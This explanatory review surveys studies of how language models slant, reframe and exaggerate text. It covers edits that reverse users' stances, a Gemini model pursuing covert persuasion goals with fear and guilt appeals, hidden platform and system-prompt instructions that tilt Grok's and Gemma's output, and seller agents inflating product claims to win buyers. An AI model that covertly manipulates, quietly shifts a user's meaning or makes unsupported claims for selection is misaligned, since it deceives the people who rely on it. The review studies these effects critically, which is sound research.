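A model can make opinions more extreme without slanting them towards one side. If it moves a favourable post from 0.70 to 0.85 on the stance scale and an unfavourable one from 0.30 to 0.15, both become more extreme, but the average doesn't change. If it still moves the favourable post to 0.85 but moves the unfavourable one to 0.35, the average rises by 0.10, which is a slant even though the unfavourable post has become milder.

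Tsirtsis and colleagues designed their editing experiment to measure slant. They used nine models from five families and 13 contested topics. In one task the models improved tweets, and in the other they turned single-sentence arguments into posts, in both cases with the instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. For each text, the bias was the difference

bias = y − x

where x is the stance score of the original and y is the score of the model's version. The tweets on each topic included equal numbers in favour and against, up to 200 of each where enough were available.

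Each text produced 15 outputs that resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the results seem more certain than they are. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that separates an overall average from variation between groups:

bias = average bias + effect of the original stance + effect of the particular text + effect of the request's wording

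With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the slant (the average bias) was toward "in favour" for abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and toward "against" only for atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

The main analysis excluded outputs that switched to the opposite side, on the grounds that few people would publish them. But these reversals were common on some topics. The table below shows the percentage of outputs that reversed, according to the stance scores, for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment.

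| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Gun control | 0% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

Luna reversed fewer posts, but its reversals on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty went mostly in the same direction as Gemma's. All nine models turned arguments for the death penalty into posts against it much more often than the reverse.

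Some reversals are plainly errors. One tweet mocked a report of cracking ice as "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, dropped the hashtag, treated the alarm as sincere and added that "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer", though the draft mentioned no research. The new post no longer expresses the user's opinion. Many people would still prefer it because it is closer to the science, and Röttger and colleagues point out in *IssueBench* that a consistent stance is desirable on some issues.

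The pattern looks only partly political. A left-leaning model would be expected to make posts about Trump less favourable, but posts about both Trump and Clinton became more favourable. A general preference for warm, constructive wording would explain this. It might also explain the death penalty result, since the case in favour is often harsh and softening it could make it resemble the case against. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their stance scores are sensitive to tone, so some of the measured slant may be warmer wording that readers would not mistake for a change of opinion.

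The researchers tested whether the models' stated opinions predict the slant. They asked each model to write a statement about each topic, scored the statements, and compared the scores with the editing bias. The correlation was .41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. Asking a model about its opinions is therefore a weak way to predict how it will slant someone else's post.

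The models' statements about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to push posts against it. The published examples suggest why. In one, Gemma rewrote a tweet arguing that Jesus was never real as a respectful post about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Gemma may only have been removing the scorn, but the scorn was much of what made the tweet atheist.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated about 80,000 Twitter users who repeatedly adjusted their opinions to the posts of people they followed. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the model's one-off bias. This figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about how people change their minds, especially how stubborn they are.

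### Changed meaning in edited essays

Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of student essays about self-driving cars even when asked only to correct the grammar. In one example, a student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the benefits. The edit kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though it no longer followed.

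Much of the headline change under "grammar-only" editing is probably an effect of the prompt. In the main experiment, the grammar request came with the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that acts on those comments will change the content, even if it is asked to edit only the grammar. The appendix includes grammar edits without the comments. On one of the researchers' maps of meaning, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by an average of 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them.

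The experiment's "minimal" edits were also larger than that label suggests. The prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". On a second map, and without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.240 under this prompt and 0.051 under the grammar prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash moved them by 0.347 and 0.039. A person who wants to keep their meaning would do much better to ask for grammar corrections than for a rewrite of the same length.

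Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked, and 45 to write alone. About half of the people with access relied on the model heavily. An LLM judge classified each essay as for, against or neutral, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, for example from 20 to 34 essays in 100.

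The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Those with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written something neutral without it. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

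### Framing in news summaries

A model that shortens a text also affects its framing by choosing what to keep. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 mostly older systems. It counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning responsibility or using evaluative words. In one case, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a system described "a growing scandal" instead.

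Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts then checked 320 of the labels. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and considered 16.3% of the summaries labelled "not framed" to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals:

framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

If the judges label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is about 53%, which is roughly the rate for human-written summaries of political news. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate. For health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

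The correction uses the same two percentages for the human summaries, although the experts checked only summaries written by models. If the measurement errs differently on human summaries, that could explain part of the gap between people and models. Comparing the models with each other is more informative about where the framing comes from. Models with extra training on BBC summaries produced framed summaries less often than their base versions, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. This suggests a model's framing depends partly on the examples it learned from, though a narrowly trained model may also just write plainer sentences.

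Summaries can often change a text's framing without consistently leaning one way. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentiment of 1,000 news interviews with that of their summaries. Four older models changed the sentiment in 22–26% of cases. Between 9% and 13% of the summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7–9% went from neutral to negative, so the models had at most a slight tendency to soften the text. Some of these changes may be labelling errors, because another model labelled the sentiment.

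### More extreme or more neutral?

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users wrote more neutral essays. Both results can be right because the experiments differed in what the models received, what the researchers measured and who used the tool.

In the British study, the model always received the writer's position, even if only as a number, so it had a side to argue. Writers in the American study could ask for an essay on money and happiness without saying what they thought. A model given no position to defend may well write a balanced essay, especially when "it depends" is a natural answer to the question. The British propositions were political and called for agreement or disagreement.

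The measures also capture different things. One is an average of how extreme people seem, and the other is a count of how many take no side, so both can rise together. Suppose 10 of 100 essays written without AI are neutral and the other 90 are each 20 points from the middle of a scale, which makes the average distance 18. If 17 are neutral with AI and the other 83 are each 27 points from the middle, the number of neutral essays rises by 70% and the average distance rises to 22.4.

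In the British study, Röttger and colleagues compared two paragraphs by the same person, so differences between people could not produce their result. In the American study, Abdulhai and colleagues compared people who chose to rely on the model with people who had no access to it. The British result is therefore stronger evidence of what the models do. The American result is better evidence of what people publish when they hand over most of the work, whether or not the model is the reason.

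In its other experiment, the American team gave models drafts that already took a position. By the researchers' reading, the essays moved toward support for self-driving cars rather than becoming uniformly neutral. This fits the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, which can make one person's text more extreme and another's more neutral. A model's version of a wry feminist tweet raised its score from 0.70 to 0.97, making a supportive post more emphatic. The same shift would move a mild criticism of feminism closer to the middle. A study that reported only the average change in extremity would not show this, so studies should also report results separately for each side.

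A direct test would have the same people write about the same questions, with a random half of them telling the model their opinion. If the explanation above is correct, the texts should become more emphatic when writers tell the model their opinion and more neutral when they don't.

### Fear appeals

Models appear to soften angry political writing, but the evidence that they soften fear is much weaker. In the British study, perceived anger fell by 3.7 points and perceived fear by only 0.7. Readers were also judging how fearful the writer seemed, not how much the text stressed danger, and a writer can seem calm while warning that a policy will lead to deaths.

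Work on everyday messages shows a similar difference between hostility and worry. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four small open models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and distress. They trained programs to estimate those qualities from the text, and compared the estimates for the polished versions with the ratings of the originals. After polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates of toxicity kept 42% of their original accuracy, while those of distress kept 86%. Messages at every level of distress seemed more distressed after polishing, and calm ones rose by 0.61 standard deviations.

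These "readers" were programs, and the distress was people's reaction to news stories, so the result may not apply to political fear appeals. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3 14B, which changed only about 10% of each message, preserved nearly all the signals.

In one of their examples, a model changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The edit removed the insult but kept the warning, and the danger now seems inevitable. A reader might find the second version more frightening because it sounds like a sober assessment.

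The word counts by Abdulhai and colleagues are also evidence against a general softening. In general revisions, the three models increased negative words by 24–38% and positive words by more. But a word list cannot distinguish a warning about crashes from a promise to prevent them, and the models' essays contained many such promises.

None of these experiments counted fear appeals directly, but they suggest that models asked only to edit or expand a political text do not, on average, make the writer seem more afraid. This slightly supports the view that a strong fear appeal in such a text came from the person's draft or from an instruction. However, an average over 100 propositions could miss topics on which models add warnings, and the climate tweet shows that a single edit can turn a joke about alarm into real alarm.

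## What instructions add, from the user and from the platform

Models readily write fear appeals when instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds of them chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model tried to persuade them to adopt a position the researchers had chosen, such as opposing a high-speed railway.

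The researchers put this goal in the system prompt, where participants could not see it. One version of the prompt also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques. The other left the method to the model but instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The remaining third of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a model.

An LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other people, making participants doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the system prompt called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal. Fear appeals were among the most common cues in both conditions.

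The excess fraction is (30.3 − 8.8) / 30.3, so about 71% of the manipulative replies in the first condition are in excess of what the goal alone would have produced.

These are rates per reply, and every conversation had at least five exchanges. If the replies were independent, a participant who received five would have seen at least one cue 84% of the time in the first condition and 37% in the second. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that has used fear once may well use it again in the same conversation.

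### Why 8.8% is not the model's own rate

The prompt in the second condition didn't tell the model to manipulate, but it wasn't neutral. It gave the model a covert goal, and having a side to argue may be enough to make it apply some pressure. It also banned deception, which works in the opposite direction because false promises and invented dangers are among the cues. Without either instruction, the model's own tendency could therefore produce a rate higher or lower than the 8.8% measured there.

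Measuring that rate would require another condition in which Gemini discusses the same policies with no goal. The participants who read cards can't be used to measure it because no model wrote anything for them. Their results show only how much one-sided information changes people's minds.

The missing condition could change the attribution considerably. If Gemini used a cue in 2% of replies when given no goal, the goal would account for 77% of the manipulative replies in the second condition, and the goal and the call for manipulation together would account for 93% of those in the first.

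The judge's errors affect the low rate more than the high one. If the judge caught 90% of real cues and wrongly flagged 5% of clean replies, the observed rates of 30.3% and 8.8% would correspond to true rates of about 29.8% and 4.5%. The excess fraction would rise from 71% to 85%, because more than half of the apparent cues in the second condition would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but the judge did make many mistakes on the hard examples.

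How the user behaves probably matters too. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the model used more cues in both conditions. They suspect this is because real and simulated people behave differently in conversation.

The extra manipulation seems to have achieved little. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between them. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with fear or guilt appeals, while maligning others was associated with more belief change.

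These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. A participant's resistance may have led the model to appeal to fear, rather than the fear appeal causing the resistance. Either way, one can't infer from a frightening text that it persuaded anyone, or from a text's success that someone instructed the model to frighten people.

### When almost every reply counts as persuasive

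Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them which side to argue. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations that began with questions adapted from Reddit posts about mental health, politics, marketing and general knowledge. They used one prompt to generate the user's messages and another to generate the AI's. In the ordinary version, the AI's prompt asked only for the next response an AI would make.

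The LLM judge found at least one of 40 techniques in 99.96% of the AI replies it labelled (7,654 of 7,657) and in 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

Differences in length may explain more of this gap than differences in persuasion. Suppose every sentence, whoever wrote it, had a 40% chance of containing a technique. A two-sentence comment would then contain at least one technique 64% of the time, and a fifteen-sentence reply 99.95% of the time. These figures almost match the real ones, even though the example assumes no difference between people and models. Comparing the number of techniques per 100 words would be fairer.

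The definition is also very broad. The most common technique was "logical appeal", and one example the researchers gave the judge explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings. That explanation may well push a smoker toward using patches, but so would almost any useful answer to the question.

The judge could list up to three techniques per reply. Its precision in the researchers' test was 58.3%, which suggests that about four in ten of the techniques it listed were marked by neither expert. The scoring may explain part of this, if it counted three slots even for a reply with only one real technique.

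A measure that is already at 99.96% can't show what an instruction adds. Even if a request to persuade raised the rate to 100%, the excess fraction would be 0.04%, and one would conclude that such requests make no difference. The individual techniques are more useful:

| Technique | Ordinary prompt | Told to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing (presenting the facts in a favourable or unfavourable light) | 34.3% | about 53% |
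| Reflective thinking (prompting the user to think the matter through) | about 21% | 3.7% |

The request mostly made the models rely more on techniques they already used. It accounts for about 11% of the replies with logical appeals and 35% of those with framing, as measured by the excess fraction. It also nearly eliminated reflective thinking, so the models asked users fewer questions and made more statements.

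We can't attribute all of this to the request to persuade, because the two prompts differed in other ways. Besides telling the model to convince the user that its answer was correct, the persuasive prompt described it as an expert in simplifying complex information. Such an expert might give more explanations and ask fewer questions even without trying to persuade anyone.

Poungpeth and colleagues also varied how the simulated users wrote, using 15 styles that included arguing, venting and telling anecdotes. Style had little effect on the overall mix of techniques, but topic had a large effect. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of all replies. Someone comparing two prompts on different topics could therefore mistake the effect of the topic for that of the instruction.

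Human replies appealed to negative emotions 10.3 percentage points more often than the models' replies did, and only human replies contained threats. This is further evidence that models with no side to argue don't usually try to frighten people, although the negative-emotion category also covers emotions besides fear.

### Details that change the framing by accident

A user's request can change the persuasive framing even when it doesn't ask for a change. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write pairs of persuasive messages. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether they described the recipient as female or male. GPT-4o compared the messages in each pair on 19 features of persuasive language, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second text.

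In one pair of messages, Llama 3.3 wrote to a sibling about learning a language together. It described the idea to a brother as "a game-changer for our careers" and to a sister as "quality time together". Across the models, messages to women were generally warmer, more polite and more emotional, while messages to men were more direct and relied more on logic.

The result is fairly robust for a study that depends on an LLM judge. A second judge from another company ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.85 for messages. Replacing words such as "woman" with neutral ones barely changed the scores, so the judge was not simply reacting to those words. Human readers of the Llama texts noticed the same difference in warmth and assertiveness.

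However, Pauli and colleagues compared messages to women only with messages to men. Without a prompt that left out the recipient's gender, we can't tell whether the models wrote differently for women, for men or for both. The researchers also tested political arguments, but those prompts asked the model to target a female or male audience, which comes close to asking for different framing. The messages are therefore better evidence of an accidental effect than the arguments.

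Changing one word of a prompt to make the recipient a female colleague makes the message warmer, and changing the model mostly affects how much warmer. In a controlled comparison, much of the difference would therefore be attributed to the prompt. But the user only mentioned who the message was for, and the association between women and warmth came from the models. The models share that association, so replacing one model with another does not remove it.

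Changing a word of the prompt in an experiment can establish that the prompt caused the persuasive framing, but not that the user asked for it. That depends on what the word meant to the person who typed it.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave the models either a sincere reason for the request ("because") or a false one ("pretending that"). Messages with a false reason tended to be more emotional and playful, while those with a sincere reason tended to be more formal, although some models showed no difference. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the requests with a false reason. A user who gives a false reason has revealed an intention to mislead, so it's easier to say that the user asked for the result, even though the request never mentioned emotion.

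### Asking for accuracy

An instruction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary made broader claims than its source, for example by turning a result about the patients in a trial into a statement about patients in general.

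In one case, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This claim goes beyond the source the model was given, so it is exaggeration in the sense used for Tang and colleagues' product descriptions. But the researchers also counted any change from the past to the present tense, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", which many readers wouldn't notice.

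They tried a plain request for a summary, a request to work through the problem step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies. For the four newer models that received all three requests, the table gives the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one broad claim. Of the original abstracts, 20% contained at least one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
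|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad claim by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds are the number of summaries with a broad claim divided by the number without one, so they can rise by a larger factor than the share of summaries with a broad claim. For ChatGPT-4o, that share rose from 65% to 80%, while the odds more than doubled, from 65/35 to 80/20.

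The effect of the request also differed strongly between models. DeepSeek's rate rose by 41 points and ChatGPT-4o's by 15, while Claude's fell by 7. Each figure is based on only 100 summaries, so the changes for Claude and Llama could easily be due to chance, but DeepSeek's could not. Asking for accuracy would have made DeepSeek's summaries considerably less faithful, but might have improved Claude's slightly.

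Most of ChatGPT-4o's exaggeration didn't depend on the request for accuracy. When the user asked only for a summary, its rate of broad claims was already 45 points above that of the original abstracts. By the excess fraction, the accuracy request accounts for 19% of the ChatGPT-4o summaries with broad claims and 47% of the DeepSeek ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They did not test this, and simpler explanations are possible. For example, the request may have produced longer summaries, which would have had more room for a broad claim.

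The newest of these models dates from early 2025, and the direction of the effect may have changed since. GPT-6-astra, by contrast, hedged too much when Liao and colleagues asked it for a scientifically accurate revision. Together, these results show that a request for accuracy can push a text in either direction, though they don't directly contradict each other because the tasks were different.

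A model's settings can affect exaggeration as much as the wording of the prompt. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%. A programmer can choose the temperature, but a user of the company's app usually can't, so the two may get different amounts of exaggeration from the same model and the same request.

### The audit of "Explain this post"

The best evidence about a real company's instructions is X's published template for "Explain this post". The template gives Grok the post's address, four guidelines and a request for three short pieces of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the template to test whether Grok's explanations favoured one side of the abortion debate.

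They started with tweets from 2016 that people had already labelled by stance. They kept only those still online, took at most one from each account and balanced the two sides, which left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They put each post's address into the template and sent the resulting prompt to Grok 4.1 Fast five times, with web search switched on. With three claims per answer, this gave 78 × 5 × 3 = 1,170 claims.

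GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. The researchers had given it 15 labelled examples to show how to tell them apart. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it.

The researchers summarized the imbalance in two measures:

support bias = share of pro-life claims about pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims about pro-choice posts

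opposition bias = share of pro-life claims about pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims about pro-life posts

The researchers estimated Grok's support bias and opposition bias with a mixed-effects model, as in their editing experiment. Both would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. The support bias was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38), and the opposition bias was 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Grok therefore favored the pro-life side mainly by backing up its posts more often, and was only slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts.

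This alone doesn't show that X's instructions were responsible. Grok might have leaned that way without them, or supporting material might have been easier to find for the claims in the 39 pro-life posts. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure four times with the same posts and model, leaving out a different guideline each time.

The first guideline, which asks for relevant and informative context, made the claims more neutral. The fourth, which asks for scientific studies and evidence, made them less neutral. Only the third increased both biases significantly. It asks for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary while remaining objective ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions).

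Adding the third guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28, and the opposition bias by 0.05. It accounts for about five sixths of the support bias. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant, but 78 posts are too few to rule out a small one.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion or favour either side. The pro-life lean came from how Grok responded to it, perhaps because Grok treated the pro-choice position as the mainstream one. Another model might have responded differently or not at all, so testing the guideline on other models would show how much of the effect depends on the model.

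It also doesn't show which part of the guideline matters. A summary by the same researchers, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole guideline at once, so the word "based" could be just as important. Testing each phrase separately would be an easy way to settle this.

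The judge is another source of uncertainty. One of its examples of a pro-choice claim is a research finding that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month. By this standard, an accurate fact counts as taking a side if it helps that side, so the bias doesn't show that Grok's claims were false. The judge's five examples of pro-life claims also included a duplicate, so it had one fewer distinct example for that side. Such flaws could distort the original bias of 0.24 more easily than the change of 0.20, because the same judge labelled the claims with and without the guideline.

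The audit covers one topic and posts that were about ten years old. It also concerns annotation rather than co-writing, because Grok adds context for the reader without changing the author's words. We can't use the result to estimate how often hidden instructions slant posts that people write with AI.

### A hidden sentence in a writing tool

A test with invented instructions comes closer to co-writing. In a follow-up to their experiment in which models improved people's tweets, Tsirtsis and colleagues added one of six sentences about political views to Gemma 3 12B's system prompt. The sentences ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". The original prompt, with no such sentence, was the middle of the scale.

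The slant generally moved in the expected direction. As the sentence became more liberal, the edits became more favourable to Hillary Clinton and less favourable to Donald Trump. On abortion, Gemma's usual push toward "in favour" weakened as the sentence became more conservative and eventually reversed.

A single added sentence describing the model's own views affected how it edited other people's posts, even though the sentence contained no instruction to change anyone's opinion. The system prompt still included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning, but that was not enough to prevent the effect.

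The researchers included this test mainly to check their stance scores. If the scores had stayed the same whatever the political sentence, they would probably not have been measuring political slant. The scores did change, which suggests that they measure slant, but the test covered only one fairly small model, and a larger one might follow the instruction to preserve meaning more closely.

The Grok experiment used X's real template without having Grok edit anyone's text. In the other experiment, Gemma did edit text, but the researchers wrote the political sentences themselves. Neither experiment shows that a company has slanted its users' writing in this way, though together they show that it would be easy to do.

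### When the prompt belongs to the company

A prompt can include instructions that an ordinary user would not have written or seen, although in everyday speech "the prompt" means what the user typed. The covert goal in the Gemini experiments, X's third guideline and the political sentences given to Gemma were all in such instructions. A finding that the prompt caused the framing is therefore not evidence that the user caused it until we know whose part of the prompt was responsible.

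Hidden instructions can also distort a controlled comparison. Suppose a writing app adds 12 exaggerated claims per 100 sentences whether the user types "improve this" or "polish this". A tester who can change only the user's request may attribute the exaggeration to the model, but the app's system prompt could also have caused it, since it was present in both tests.

Comparing two apps has a similar problem. They may use different models, system prompts and temperatures, and any of these could cause a difference in their output. Wachter and colleagues stress that platforms' decisions can affect both the direction and the size of the bias, so even two apps with the same model may frame a text differently.

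A tester who knows which model an app uses can sometimes separate the model's effect from the platform's by sending the same drafts and requests directly to the model through its developer interface. If the model alone adds 4 exaggerated claims per 100 sentences and the app adds 12, the other 8 come from something the company added, which could be its system prompt, its settings or a later step that chooses among several drafts. The comparison works only if the app and the developer interface run the same version of the model, which outsiders often can't confirm.

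To find out which instruction was responsible, someone would have to remove them one at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's template. The company can do this at any time, but outsiders need a copy of the instructions.

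## Exaggeration in commercial text

Commercial claims are often easier to check than political ones, because a product either has a feature or lacks it. Tang and colleagues built a market in which models wrote the sales copy for real products. The products were twenty data-collection tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Each tool looks up an Amazon product or Instagram account and returns data fields such as price, rating or follower count. To establish what each tool could do, the researchers ran it on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields it returned.

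They then gave each tool a seller agent, a language model that could rewrite the tool's description without anyone's approval. In every round, the seller received the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts, one sample of its output, all ten current listings, and how often buyers had just chosen each tool. Its only stated objective was to be selected more often. The buyers, also models, chose a tool from the descriptions alone. Descriptions were limited to 300 characters and could not mention price, so sellers could compete only through what they said the tool did. The sellers had 19 chances to rewrite their descriptions.

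A promised field counts as unsupported if the vendor's sample output lacks it, and as overclaimed if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts. The table gives the average number of unsupported and overclaimed fields per listing in the vendors' originals and in the last five rounds. The four other models are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

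| | Vendors' originals | Four other models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed, Amazon | 0.4 | 0.9–1.6 | 5.6 |
| Overclaimed, Instagram | 0.2 | 0.4–1.0 | 4.4 |
| Unsupported, Amazon | 0.5 | 0.5–0.7 | 4.5 |
| Unsupported, Instagram | 0.0 | 0.1–0.4 | 3.7 |

On Amazon, the four other models at least doubled the number of overclaimed fields but added hardly any unsupported ones, so most of their new false claims were about fields that appeared in the sample. Some tools, for example, cover only products on a bestseller list. A seller who sees a full record for one bestseller has some reason to promise those fields, even though the tool returns nothing for most other products. These claims are inaccurate, but they are not exaggerations in the sense of going beyond the writer's evidence. Gemini's false claims mostly were exaggerations in this sense, since about half the fields in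 its listings were missing from the sample.

Tang and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the seller's evidence contradicts an unsupported claim, because a field missing from one record can be present in others. Two of the 20 tools never produced a usable record, so any field their sellers named counted as unsupported. But all five models worked from the same samples, so this can't explain the difference between them.

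Gemini's sellers also copied the most popular listings until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then chose the first tool in a shuffled list 61–79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of questions for which they chose a tool that could supply the answer fell from about 89% to 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. With the other sellers, this share ended at most seven percentage points below where it started.

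### One sentence that changed one model

Tang and colleagues repeated the Amazon market for ten rounds with two other objectives. One kept the original sentence and told the seller to describe only what its tool returns. The other replaced it with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected. These are the unsupported claims per listing, averaged over rounds five to nine:

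| Objective | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Be selected more often | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| The same, plus describe only what the tool returns | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 0.5 | 5.4 |

This is the clearest interaction between a real model and a real prompt in the evidence on exaggeration. If a vendor moves from GPT-5.6 Sol with the accuracy sentence in the prompt to Gemini without it, unsupported claims rise from 0.6 to 3.9 per listing, an increase of 3.3. Dropping only the sentence would have lowered the number by 0.1, and switching only the model would have raised it by 0.2. The other 3.2 appear only when the vendor makes both changes.

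Anyone testing only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the accuracy sentence was useless, because that model had almost nothing to correct. Its figure of 0.5 was the same as for the vendors' originals, and Tang and colleagues note that none of the four milder models removed the unsupported claims already in those originals.

The figures for the original objective are averages of three runs, but each new objective was run only once. Gemini's average varied between runs from 3.0 to 4.7 in the last five rounds of the full-length markets, so the increase to 5.4 under pressure could be partly chance. The drop to 0.8 is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

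### Did the exaggeration come from the model?

Tang and colleagues conclude that any strategy the sellers adopted "comes from the model and not from the prompt". The gap between Gemini and the other models supports this. However, adding a sentence about accuracy to the prompt removed about four fifths of Gemini's unsupported claims, so the exaggeration also depended on what the prompt had left out.

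All five models also listed more fields than the vendors had, possibly in part because they shared a sales objective. A comparison with sellers asked only to describe the tool would have shown how much of this increase came from a general habit of writing fuller descriptions.

The sales counts and competing listings were part of the prompt too. One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the buyers' questions. In one market, its Gemini seller changed the description as follows:

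| Round | How the listing presented the tool | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Database of sellers' emails and phone numbers | 0 |
| 1 | Seller database, with more fields and search terms | 0 |
| 4 | Product and seller scraper (a tool that extracts data from web pages) | 10 |
| 6 | Product scraper | 17 |
| 8 | Database for finding sellers to contact | 0 |
| 12 | Product scraper | 40 |
| 19 | Product scraper | 35 |

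Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so apart from chance, only the prompt could have changed Gemini's behaviour as a seller from one round to the next. The prompt showed which listings buyers were choosing, and Gemini copied their opening sentence and list of fields. In the markets where the other four models sold to the same buyer, the same tool ended up as a seller database that nobody chose. Sales information gave all five models the same incentive to copy popular listings, but only Gemini did so.

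Even the sales information soon differed between models. All ten sellers in a market used the same model, so after the first rewrite each model received listings it had written itself. A small difference in honesty could grow as each seller tried to match its rivals' inflated listings. The final figure of 5.6 overclaimed fields therefore describes a market made up entirely of Gemini sellers, and a single Gemini seller among more restrained competitors might have exaggerated less. Still, this feedback doesn't explain the whole gap, since within three rewrites Gemini's unsupported claims had passed the highest level any other model reached.

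Each model also ran in its vendor's software, such as Claude Code for Claude and Antigravity for Gemini, which adds its own system prompt. The researchers say that they compared each model together with its software, so part of Gemini's exaggeration could come from Antigravity.

### Telling sellers to be honest

The accuracy sentence worked well for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but similar sentences had much less effect in the simulated market in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Four older models acted as merchants and wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's attributes and its rivals' listings. The researchers counted an added attribute as a fabrication if the product's full record did not support it.

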